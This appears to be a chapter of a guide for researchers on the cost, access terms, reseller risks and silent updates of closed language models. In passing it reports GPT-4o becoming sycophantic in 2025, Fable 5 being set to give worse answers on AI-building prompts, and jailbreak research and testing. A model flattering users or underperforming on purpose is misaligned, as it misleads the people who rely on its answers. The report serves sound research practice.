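When an agent rereads its full history at every step, its total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In an invented example, an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and works for 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, reads 2.7 million input tokens to finish one task. At $8 per million, that input costs $21.60. The model writes 500 of the tokens added at each step, and this output costs another $1. A benchmark may contain hundreds of such tasks.

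The best public accounts of what such studies cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their agents made 21,730 attempts at individual tasks for about $40,000, or just under $2 an attempt. In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, April 2026), the EvalEval Coalition, which maintains a shared format for test results, compared these costs with those of other benchmarks.

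Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, worked out the cost of taking one agent through each HAL benchmark once.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published computations | 45 | $66 | $510 |
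| SciCode | Writes scientific code | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Fixes bugs in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Completes tasks on live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Running a typical agent through all of HAL's benchmarks costs about $800. Costs are highest when an expensive model is paired with software that uses many tokens. The HAL team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

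Some benchmarks cost far more per run. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The EvalEval accounting puts the API bill for OpenAI's o1, an older model, at about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading with a small model adds $1,320, and GPU time for the agents brings the total to about $9,500. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 a paper, twice the API bill for the replication itself. OpenAI also made a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200.

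The token formula also leaves out the cost of rented hardware. In MLE-Bench, where agents enter 75 data-science competitions, GPU time accounted for about $2,700 of a bill of roughly $5,500.

All these totals cover a single run, but agents' results vary between runs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the HAL total from $40,000 to about $320,000 and the cost of one agent's PaperBench result to more than $75,000. A study that only compares average scores could use fewer runs, but measuring an agent's reliability requires paying for repeats.

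Kapoor and colleagues calculated these figures at the rates of 24 September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times what Opus 5.5 costs now. The totals are hard to rescale because some prices have risen and newer models often work for longer on each task. GPT-5, for example, cost $1.25 and $10, much less than GPT-6.2 Astra does today. Agent studies are still not cheap, even though some prices have fallen. In October 2026, according to Willison, Artificial Analysis's own set of tests cost $1,336 to run on a small Qwen model, $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1.

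### What the extra money buys

Higher spending did not reliably bring higher accuracy in the HAL results. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks using a browser tool called Browser-Use, while GPT-5 cost $171 and completed 42% using a different tool, SeeAct. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, determines how much text the model reads at each step, and it can affect the bill as much as the model's price does. On GAIA, o3 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly for about $2,830 in what appears to be the most expensive run, while another agent answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

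Those pairs differ in both model and scaffold, so they can't isolate the effect of spending more. The HAL team's test of reasoning effort comes closer. In each of 36 comparisons, they ran the same model at lower and higher effort. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates this result, since some of the 21 were ties. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one of the nine benchmarks.

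However, agents that used more tokens tended to score higher on six of the nine benchmarks, and most of the HAL results are single runs, so small differences may be noise. In Moon's mathematics test, Claude Fable 5 solved 30 of 30 problems at 22 cents a call and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of 30 at 2 cents. The two extra solutions may be worth the higher price to some researchers, although 30 problems are too few to be sure that the difference is real. The political scientist can check whether an expensive model is worth the price for her own task by testing it against a cheap one on 500 hand-labelled articles, which costs about $25 with Fable 5.2 and 30 cents with Haiku 5.5, including reasoning tokens.

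### Cutting the bill

Lowering the reasoning effort often saves the most money. *The Reasoning Tax* found that higher effort mostly shifted spending towards hidden reasoning and brought small gains in accuracy. It described heavy reasoning as wasteful for sorting, formatting and short answers, a group that includes topic labelling. At the lowest setting, the political scientist's bill could fall most of the way from $37,500 back to $7,500. She should first check the cheaper setting against her hand labels, because some categories may need more reasoning.

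Batch processing would cut the cost of this kind of study from $37,500 to $18,750 with little drawback, because OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the results. OpenAI also takes 30% or 40% off certain models for background requests that can wait two or eight hours. Agents gain little from these discounts because they need each answer before they can take the next step, and Anthropic has no batch mode for its hosted agent service.

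Caching saves money when many requests begin with the same text. The provider stores the processed opening and charges much less to reuse it, $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2 and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $8 for fresh input. If the political scientist adds a 2,000-token codebook with definitions and examples, sending it 50,000 times costs $800 a pass, more than the articles and answers together. With caching it costs $20 to $40, plus a small charge for storage. The codebook has to come first in every request, with identical wording, and each request has to arrive before the stored copy expires, which can be after five minutes. Caching cannot reduce the $37,500 bill by much, because input makes up only $6,000 of it.

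Caching matters far more for agents, because nearly everything an agent reads at each step is repeated. The 50-step agent described above would cost about $3 a task on GPT-6.2 Astra with caching, instead of about $23. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of spending on coding agents, though that share is probably too high for research in general. When Artificial Analysis ran its tests on Gemini 4 Argon, reusing cached text accounted for 11% of the cost and storing it for another 37%. Researchers planning an agent study should compare cache prices as well as list prices. Fable 5.2 has the same list price as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its cache price is half as much.

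On paper, switching to a smaller model saves the most. The full labelling study costs $469 on Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. On hard problems, however, small models can reason at great length and still fail. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, found that a Qwen model with 9 billion weights used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model from the same family used 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model therefore used about 14 times as many tokens for each correct answer, which would cancel out a tenfold price advantage but not an eightyfold one. A compromise is to run every item through a cheap model and send only the doubtful ones to an expensive model. Moon describes a 2023 system called FrugalGPT that works this way. The drawback for research is that the two models may make different kinds of mistakes, and the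 difficult texts may not be spread evenly across the groups being compared.

Some discounts require customers to let the provider use their data. In August 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 at $1.25 per million input tokens, or $0.10 to customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products. Such an offer is a poor choice for interview transcripts or an unpublished test. Free credits and research programmes can also lower the bill, and the next section covers them with the other terms of access.

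#### Running fewer items

The political scientist may only need to label the whole collection once, with her main wording, and could run the other 14 passes on a random sample of 2,000 articles. If 30% of the articles are about the economy, a sample of that size estimates the share to within about two percentage points. With reasoning, the full pass costs $2,500 and the other 14 cost $1,400, for a total of $3,900 instead of $37,500. Batch processing would halve the $3,900. The sample is less useful for rare categories, because a topic that makes up 1% of the articles would appear only about 20 times, too few to show whether the wording matters for it.

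Benchmarks allow a similar shortcut, but the savings depend on the type of test. They are very large for static tests, where the model answers one question at a time. The Hugging Face accounting reports research on HELM, a large Stanford suite of tests, that used 100 to 200 times less computing and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another project cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Most questions add little information because nearly every strong model gets them right.

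Agent benchmarks shrink much less. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task with pass rate p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p). This value is highest at 50% and falls to zero for tasks that every agent or no agent solves. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a run roughly 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. Agent benchmarks have few tasks to begin with, and the ones that remain are still long.

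Agents ranked in nearly the same order on the filtered tasks as on the full benchmark. Ndzomga tested the filter on agents that had played no part in choosing the tasks, and the average correlation between the short and full rankings was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across methods, even the weakest of his best results put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Scores on the full benchmark were harder to predict, especially when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. A team can therefore use the short version to compare agents, but should not use it to report that an agent solves, say, 60% of the full benchmark. Someone also has to run five to ten agents on all the tasks first to find those of middling difficulty. The method failed on SciCode because only four tasks were in that range.

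A 58% reduction, the median in Ndzomga's study, would cut the cost of eight runs of everything in the HAL figures from $320,000 to about $134,000, which is still more than many research groups could spend on one study.

#### Using results that already exist

Researchers can save money by reusing results that others have already paid for. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their agents, about 2.5 billion tokens of text, and Ndzomga did his whole analysis on published results of this kind, without any new agent runs. The EvalEval Coalition wants test results in a common format so that other teams can do the same. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined, but gives no calculation. The claim seems optimistic, since a second use saves about as much as the least effective agent filter.

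Published outputs are also limited to particular models, often no longer the newest, and to prompts and scaffolds that another team chose. Researchers can use the outputs to study how agents fail, how scores vary between tasks or whether a grader is fair, but not to learn how the latest model behaves or how any model would respond to their own prompts.

### Who can afford which study

Anyone with a modest research budget can now afford to label text at per-token prices. A student can label 50,000 short articles with a small model for less than the price of a textbook, and a careful study with a top model, including checks on prompt wording and repeat runs, costs a few thousand dollars or less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of price trends, warned that reasoning models were creating a "quality divide" in favour of well-funded organisations. But it also found that their price premium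 over other models fell from 83-fold to about 50% within two quarters, after DeepSeek released an open-weight rival. Prices for single-answer work have mostly kept falling since then.

A researcher without a grant can still struggle to pay for the most expensive studies. Running a full dataset through a top model with reasoning fifteen times costs as much as a research assistant's salary in many countries, so she has to decide in advance which checks to run only on a sample. Scholars who work with very long documents, or with languages that take more tokens, have to make that choice sooner.

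Cost limits who can do research on agents. One run of one cheap agent on one benchmark costs tens or hundreds of dollars, which most groups can afford. Comparing several strong agents on several benchmarks costs tens of thousands, and measuring their reliability costs hundreds of thousands. EvalEval estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Its accounting lists academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists among those now limited by money before technical ability. HAL depended on funding from two foundations and Princeton, and on free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tested.

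Companies can afford to test their own agents many times, but outside researchers who might check the results often cannot. With ordinary funding, these researchers can test cheaper agents thoroughly, test expensive ones once, or study logs that better-funded teams have published.

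## Getting access to closed models, and on what terms

A researcher who can pay list prices rarely needs anyone's permission to use a closed model. In a country that the company serves, she can open an API account, enter a card number and send her first request the same day. Programmes for academics mostly lower the price. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run at least one. These programmes give away seats, which are personal accounts in the company's chat product, usually with its coding tools, or API credit, which is a balance to spend on tokens.

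For a study that measures something, the difference between a chat seat and API credit matters more than the dollar value. A chat window does not offer dated snapshots or log probabilities, so a seat is mainly useful for writing code, reading papers or checking a derivation. API credit pays for any version the company sells through the API, including a dated snapshot if the model has one.

These were the main official routes in early December 2026:

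| Programme | Open to | What it gives | For how long | Dated snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | Faculty and postdocs in the sciences, mathematics and engineering | Three seats | Up to 12 months | No |
| Claude Team plan for scientists (Anthropic) | Principal investigators in similar fields, for groups of up to 25 | Seats at $0 or $15 a month, with some API credit | 12 months | Only through the API credit |
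| Researcher Access Program (OpenAI) | Researchers who study AI's risks and its effects on society | Up to $1,000 of API credit | 12 months | Yes, if the model has one |
| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Usually $1,000 of API credit | Not stated | Yes, if the model has one |
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Researchers in any scientific field, outside the excluded countries | Up to $50,000 of credit per project | Not stated | Yes, if the credit is for the API |
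| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | Academics in supported countries | API credit and higher rate limits | At Google's discretion | Yes, if the model has one |

### Seats for scientists

OpenAI launched its programme in July 2026, promising 100,000 people free access through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limited eligibility to selected degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity, which left out lecturers at most teaching colleges. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* valued the access at roughly a year of a $200-a-month Pro account, and each participant could bring four collaborators.

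By August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, for a first group of 10,000, according to *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a University of Oklahoma memo to its staff. OpenAI decided to hold a lottery. If every applicant had brought four collaborators, fewer than one in six people would have got in.

The offer that opened on 23 November is smaller. Under the terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, an approved researcher gets three seats, including her own, on Plus, a lower tier than Pro. She needs a publication from the past three years in an eligible field. The fields listed are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics. Psychology, the social sciences and the humanities are not listed, although many of the studies that use language models as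 instruments come from those fields.

In August, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats on its Claude Team plan to scientists. A principal investigator, the head of a research group, proves her affiliation and then adds her students and staff. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage, cost $15 a month. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists the regular prices as $20 and $100.

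These seats are more useful for measurement than OpenAI's because they come with API credit. Anthropic's help page, also titled *Claude Team plan for scientists*, sets the credit at $20 a month for a standard seat and $100 for a premium one, pooled across the group up to $500. A group with five premium seats pays $75 a month and receives $500 in API credit. That would cover the political scientist's single pass through 50,000 articles with a top model, as long as the model did no hidden reasoning. For a larger run, the group must either spread the work over several months, risking a change in the model, or pay full price for the rest.

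The promotional terms in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) require a payment method even for free seats. The plan renews automatically after 12 months at whatever it then costs, which matters for studies longer than a year. Anthropic can also end the discount or close the account after 90 days without use, so a group that spends a season on fieldwork may need someone to use the account occasionally.

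### Credit for the API

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer grants of about $1,000, mainly to people who study AI itself. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes support for work on responsible deployment, risk and societal impact. The application page lists suggested topics from fairness to misuse but allows others, so a sociologist who studies how chatbots affect job seekers would have a reasonable case. OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with little money. It reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for the credit. Someone who applies in January may not start until late April. The credit also stays with the institution named in the application, so a postdoc who changes jobs has to apply again.

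Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering only AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*). Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month and don't reply to unsuccessful applicants, because they sometimes receive thousands of applications in a week.

A grant of $1,000 pays for two passes through the 50,000 articles on a top model without reasoning, or less than half a pass with reasoning. On the smallest models, it pays for the whole fifteen-pass design twice. $1,000 is quite a lot for a careful labelling study, but it would pay for very little work on agents.

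Of these programmes, only AI for Science has an advertised award large enough for agent research. A full award of $50,000 exceeds the roughly $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their agent runs. Anthropic used to favour biology but now invites other scientific fields and lets any researcher apply.

Applicants could easily overlook several conditions in the official rules, which Anthropic updated in August. Anthropic chooses which of its products the credit is for, so a team that needs a dated snapshot should ask for API credit in its application. Winners agree to take part in surveys and interviews run with Anthropic's tools. They also let the company use their names and photographs in advertising indefinitely and without payment, except where the law forbids it. University employees must get their university's consent first.

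Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* covers the widest range of subjects, inviting applications from faculty, staff and PhD students in any scientific discipline. Google reviews applications monthly, but the page doesn't state an amount, and Google can withdraw the credit at any time. Google Cloud separately offers up to $5,000 for a research proposal. PhD students could get up to $1,000, according to a 2024 Google eligibility page. Google's *Application guidelines* require a cost estimate and say applicants have to wait six to eight weeks. Google Cloud also rents out computers, so this money could instead pay for running an open-weight model.

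### What a budget cannot buy

Some models are unavailable to most paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted organisations because it has fewer safeguards on biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Life scientists and security teams apply through separate verification programmes. When the previous version came out in September, only US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for others.

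OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI acknowledges there that its normal safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Only institutions with a service agreement are eligible, and they apply through their account representative. A biologist at a small college who pays for the API by card probably has no account representative.

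The safeguards on the public models also complicate measurement, because Anthropic's system sends life-science research questions that users ask Fable to an Opus model instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes the backlash from researchers when this emerged in June. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the filters now interrupt 85% fewer harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, but research questions still go to Opus.

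A biologist who tests Fable on drug-discovery questions may therefore publish a score that partly belongs to another model. In most of Anthropic's own benchmark results for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 completed the biology tasks that set off the safeguards. On one test of computer use, Anthropic counted such tasks as failures. The effect can be small, as on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. It could be much larger on a set made up entirely of pharmacology questions, and the researcher needs to know which model answered each one.

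Researchers can at least count refusals and redirections. At launch, Fable 5 was also set up to give worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A machine-learning researcher could easily have mistaken such an answer for the best the model could do.

#### Countries

Researchers in some countries cannot become customers at all. OpenAI's API is not directly accessible from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and neither company offers its credit programme for AI researchers in countries where its API is unavailable. The AI for Science rules exclude legal residents of nine countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, as well as residents of Crimea and two Russian-occupied regions of eastern Ukraine. The exclusion is based on residence, so a Chinese citizen living in Berlin can apply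 unless another law prevents it.

Researchers can also lose access they already have. In mid-2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could restore global access to Fable 5 only after the government lifted them, as DIGIT reported. A European team halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have had to pause its work.

#### Research that the terms forbid

Safety researchers often need a model to misbehave. Someone who studies jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, has to send many prompts that break the usage policy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts the researchers it funds from these rules. Anthropic's enforcement team acts against any account whose prompts break the rules too often, and OpenAI tells researchers who lose their accounts to appeal.

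Anthropic offers two ways around this. A researcher who works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and a researcher who specialises in jailbreaks can apply to the company's bug bounty programme. In both cases, Anthropic decides who may test its safeguards.

Technical limits can also rule out an experiment. To make it harder for competitors to copy its models, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit Claude's earlier messages in a conversation and still keep its earlier reasoning. The company said the limit would apply to all accounts with later models. Psychologists who rewrite part of a conversation to see how the model responds may have to redesign their experiments.

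#### University purchasing

Universities tend to provide access through individual user licences. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *OpenAI Impact Program* asks staff for a proposal that covers the data they plan to use and the risks. If the licences have run out, applicants can buy one from their own budget or join a waiting list. At Harvard Medical School, eligible staff and students take a training course and then choose one AI tool (*Support for writing, coding, research, and teaching*).

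Purchasing offices find API tokens harder to handle than seats. A seat has a fixed price, but the exact cost of an API study isn't known until it ends, and the bill may come from a company with which the university has no contract. A prepaid balance helps if the office insists on a fixed sum. Researchers should agree on a payment method with the office before the pilot, because a ban on paying by personal card could force them to change provider and repeat the pilot. Those who want Anthropic's scientist seats should also ask whether the university already has a Claude agreement, because Anthropic intends the plan for groups not covered by one.

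### Shadow APIs

Researchers who cannot get or afford an official account sometimes buy from a shadow API, an unofficial reseller that claims to pass requests on to a company's model but does not document how. Companies such as OpenRouter also resell access, but they disclose where they send each request. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) is the first systematic audit of shadow APIs.

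Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with public code from two major 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. In 92 of them the code called a language model through an API, and in 21 of those 92 it called a shadow API. They then searched code on GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, and repeated the search with each new address they found. In total they found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The 21 in 92 better shows how common the practice was in this field, because the count of 187 depends on how far the search reached. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted.

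Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one had a valid corporate registration, and four have since shut down.

From September to December 2025, the team audited three of the most popular services. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, 24 endpoints in all. They sent the same questions with the same settings to the official APIs and the resellers, three times each.

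The worst result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correctly answered 83.82% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam through Google's API and about 37% through the three resellers. It lost more than 40 points on a legal test. Other models lost much less, and the average drop across the three models tested on medicine and law was 15 to 17 points. In mathematics and science, one reseller stayed within 2.64 points of the official APIs on average.

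#### Identity checks

Zhang and colleagues also used LLMmap to check which models were answering. The program sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models to find the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. Three more endpoints matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official version.

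Of the 11 failures, four matched another company's model. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints, for example, looked like a small open-weight GLM model. The other seven matched a different model from the same company, in some cases a better one. Two resellers that sold Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to be serving the newer 2.5 Flash. A paper that attributed the results to Gemini 2.0 Flash would be wrong even if the newer model was better.

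When the team tested the program on endpoints whose models they knew, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the model they advertised. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce about one false alarm at most, so false alarms alone cannot explain 11 failures. However, the test covered only a few kinds of substitution, so it may overstate the program's accuracy.

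The endpoints with the biggest drop in medical accuracy were sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and LLMmap identified them as that model at all three resellers, so an identity check alone would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its hidden reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, though they could not confirm it. Resellers that charged more did not give more accurate answers.

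Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports but does not prove a conclusion about which model is answering. They add that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended, since a reseller's own supplier might have deceived it. They don't extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test, and they don't treat the use of a shadow API as misconduct in itself, given the costs and country limits that researchers face. They did not rerun the experiments in any of the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

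Resellers are a particular risk for safety studies. In one test of jailbreaks, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A team that bought from a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever it is available. Researchers in a restricted country could ask a co-author elsewhere to run the official queries, or use an open-weight model. Those who still use a reseller should test the endpoint before and throughout the study, save the raw responses and publish the endpoint's full address. Reviewers can ask for that address in any paper that names a closed model. Including it takes one line and would have exposed most of these cases.

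### Participants' data

When a researcher sends an interview transcript to a closed model, a company receives a copy. The type of account determines what the company may do with it. On their academic and team plans, OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on customers' data by default.

Anthropic says on its programme page for scientists that it does not train on their data, but on its help page it says it may use conversations to improve its products if a user opts in or submits feedback. A research assistant who rates an answer while coding an interview could therefore allow Anthropic to use that conversation. The team should agree beforehand that nobody uses the feedback buttons on participants' data.

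OpenAI reserves a different right over its academic seats. It may use researchers' data to study how people use ChatGPT, including by combining it with public information, and it promises to publish only aggregate, de-identified findings. Participants in the researchers' own studies will not know about this second research use unless the consent form mentions it.

Companies also store data to detect misuse. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it began storing all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, CMOtech UK reported. The company said it would not use the stored data for training or for anything unrelated to safety. In September it announced a system that will let enterprise customers keep the stored data on their own cloud servers. Until that system is available, customers who qualify can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. A small group on the scientists' plan may not qualify.

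OpenAI's help page for the academic seats does not specify where data is processed. On the API, both companies charge extra to process data in a region the customer chooses. A European hospital that must keep records in Europe would need that option or another written guarantee, and a free chat seat may include neither.

Universities add their own limits to the companies' terms. The University of Oklahoma tells staff not to put protected health information into OpenAI's academic workspace, because the service does not comply with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* allows Claude for data that the university classes as high-risk but not for its most restricted category, which includes export-controlled material and payment-card details. Harvard Medical School has approved its ChatGPT licence for data at Level 3 on its scale. Each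 approval covers only that university's contract, so researchers who move to another university cannot rely on it there.

An ethics board that reviews a study with human participants could ask:

- **Which account will the data go through?** A personal subscription, a free academic seat, a university licence and the API can run the same model under different terms. The board should see the terms for the account that the team will actually use.
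- **Who can read the data, and for how long?** The answer should include any storage for safety monitoring and whether company staff may look at flagged conversations.
- **Where will the company process it?** "In the cloud" is not an answer.
- **What will the team remove first?** Names and addresses are easy to strip from a transcript. In a study where participants type to a chatbot themselves, the team cannot check what they write before the company receives it, so the instructions have to warn them.
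- **Does the consent form name the company?** It should also explain that a participant who withdraws may not be able to have every copy deleted at once.
- **Is there an intermediary?** Sending participants' data through a shadow API means giving it to a stranger with no stated obligations, which a board should refuse.
- **Could the team keep the data on its own machines?** For many labelling tasks an open-weight model may be good enough.

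Boards should also ask what happens if the provider changes its terms during the study. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with a new model, and a team that upgraded to that model would have accepted terms its ethics board had never seen.

### Subsidies and dependence

OpenAI presents free access as a matter of fairness, arguing that the benefits of the best AI should not be limited to a few companies and well-funded laboratories, and that researchers should choose their own problems. This is reasonable, since few academic groups could pay for a large agent study.

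The companies have commercial reasons too. SiliconANGLE (2026) expects that free seats could help OpenAI grow its revenue from universities, and Outlook Business describes the programme as part of a strategy to embed the company's technology in research. The access is still useful to a physicist who needs help with code, but the commercial motive suggests that she should work out what she will pay later. A group with five premium Claude seats pays $900 a year under the promotion and would pay $6,000 at the regular price.

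It is less clear how far the programmes widen access. The largest awards go to established scientists at accredited institutions, and OpenAI's largest go only to selected research-intensive institutions. Historians, teaching-college lecturers and researchers in unserved countries get little from them. OpenAI's $1,000 grants are small, but the company gives preference to applicants with few resources.

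Dependence is a more serious problem when researchers study the companies that subsidise them. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which questions about their models get free credit, and Anthropic turns applicants down without giving reasons. Both can suspend an account whose research breaks their usage policies. The AI for Science rules do not give Anthropic the right to approve a paper before publication, but a team that hopes for a second grant may still choose a gentler question, and readers cannot tell from the paper whether it did.

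A hundred thousand free accounts would let more people use OpenAI's models but not inspect them, as researchers who study AI often need to do. Axios noted that OpenAI's programme does not offer access to the weights and the training data, which many of these researchers have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping the weights private helps to prevent misuse.

Subsidised studies are still worth doing, and often nobody else would pay for them. Authors should declare credits and free seats as they would a grant, giving the amount and the programme's name. They should also keep enough money of their own to finish the study at list price if the company withdraws its support. Credit from only one company is a particular risk in a study that compares companies, because the team can afford more runs, more prompts and more careful tuning for that company's model than for its rivals. To prevent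 this, the team should set the same number of runs for every model in advance and leave any surplus credit unspent.

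## Checking whether the model changed during the study

A research team needs to know that the same model answered its first and last requests. It can resend an old question and compare the answers, but these will often differ even if nothing has changed, because hosted models vary from run to run. To detect a silent update, meaning an unannounced change to the model or the system around it, the team first has to know how much its results normally vary.

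### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt is deliberate, because the provider's software usually picks each token by a random draw. At a temperature of 0 there is no draw, so in theory the answer never varies.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. His team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts differed more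 after that.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,230 when added from left to right, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If the two 4s are added first, the answer is 1,240. When one team repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result never changed. This is evidence against the explanation, held by many engineers, that the order varies because a GPU's parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times.

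An unchanged model can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because of other people's requests. A server processes many customers' prompts together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size. This changes the rounding, and so the probabilities, slightly. The change rarely matters for any one token, but it can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks. A researcher cannot see how many other people are using the model.

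The team fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the additions always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix slows the model down. A test job took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built the same idea into their free program for serving models.

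Researchers who run their own model can therefore remove this source of variation, but customers of a closed model can't. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even on a researcher's own machines, answers can still change with the number and type of GPUs, especially for reasoning models, because a tiny early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

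### Changes behind an unchanged name

In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had started agreeing with almost everything they wrote. OpenAI traced this to a training update, which it withdrew within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. If someone tried to reproduce such a test and failed, the original result could have been wrong, the method could have differed or the model could have changed.

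Models can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and a third could stop the model from considering the most likely next token. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its tests did not detect the problem and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

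The bugs affected some users more than others. When a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The routing bug affected less than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests on Google's cloud, so two laboratories could have used the same model in the same week and only one would have had a problem.

A company can change its app without changing its API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction contributed to a 3% drop on one of the company's tests. None of these changes affected the API, which is a good reason to prefer it unless the study is about the app.

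Providers announce some changes, but a busy research team can miss them. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 state that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. The watermark may be missing from Sonnet 4.6's text if the user changes the temperature, which suggests that it works through the choice of tokens. A linguist who compares Claude's word choices in October and December should check whether the watermark was added in between.

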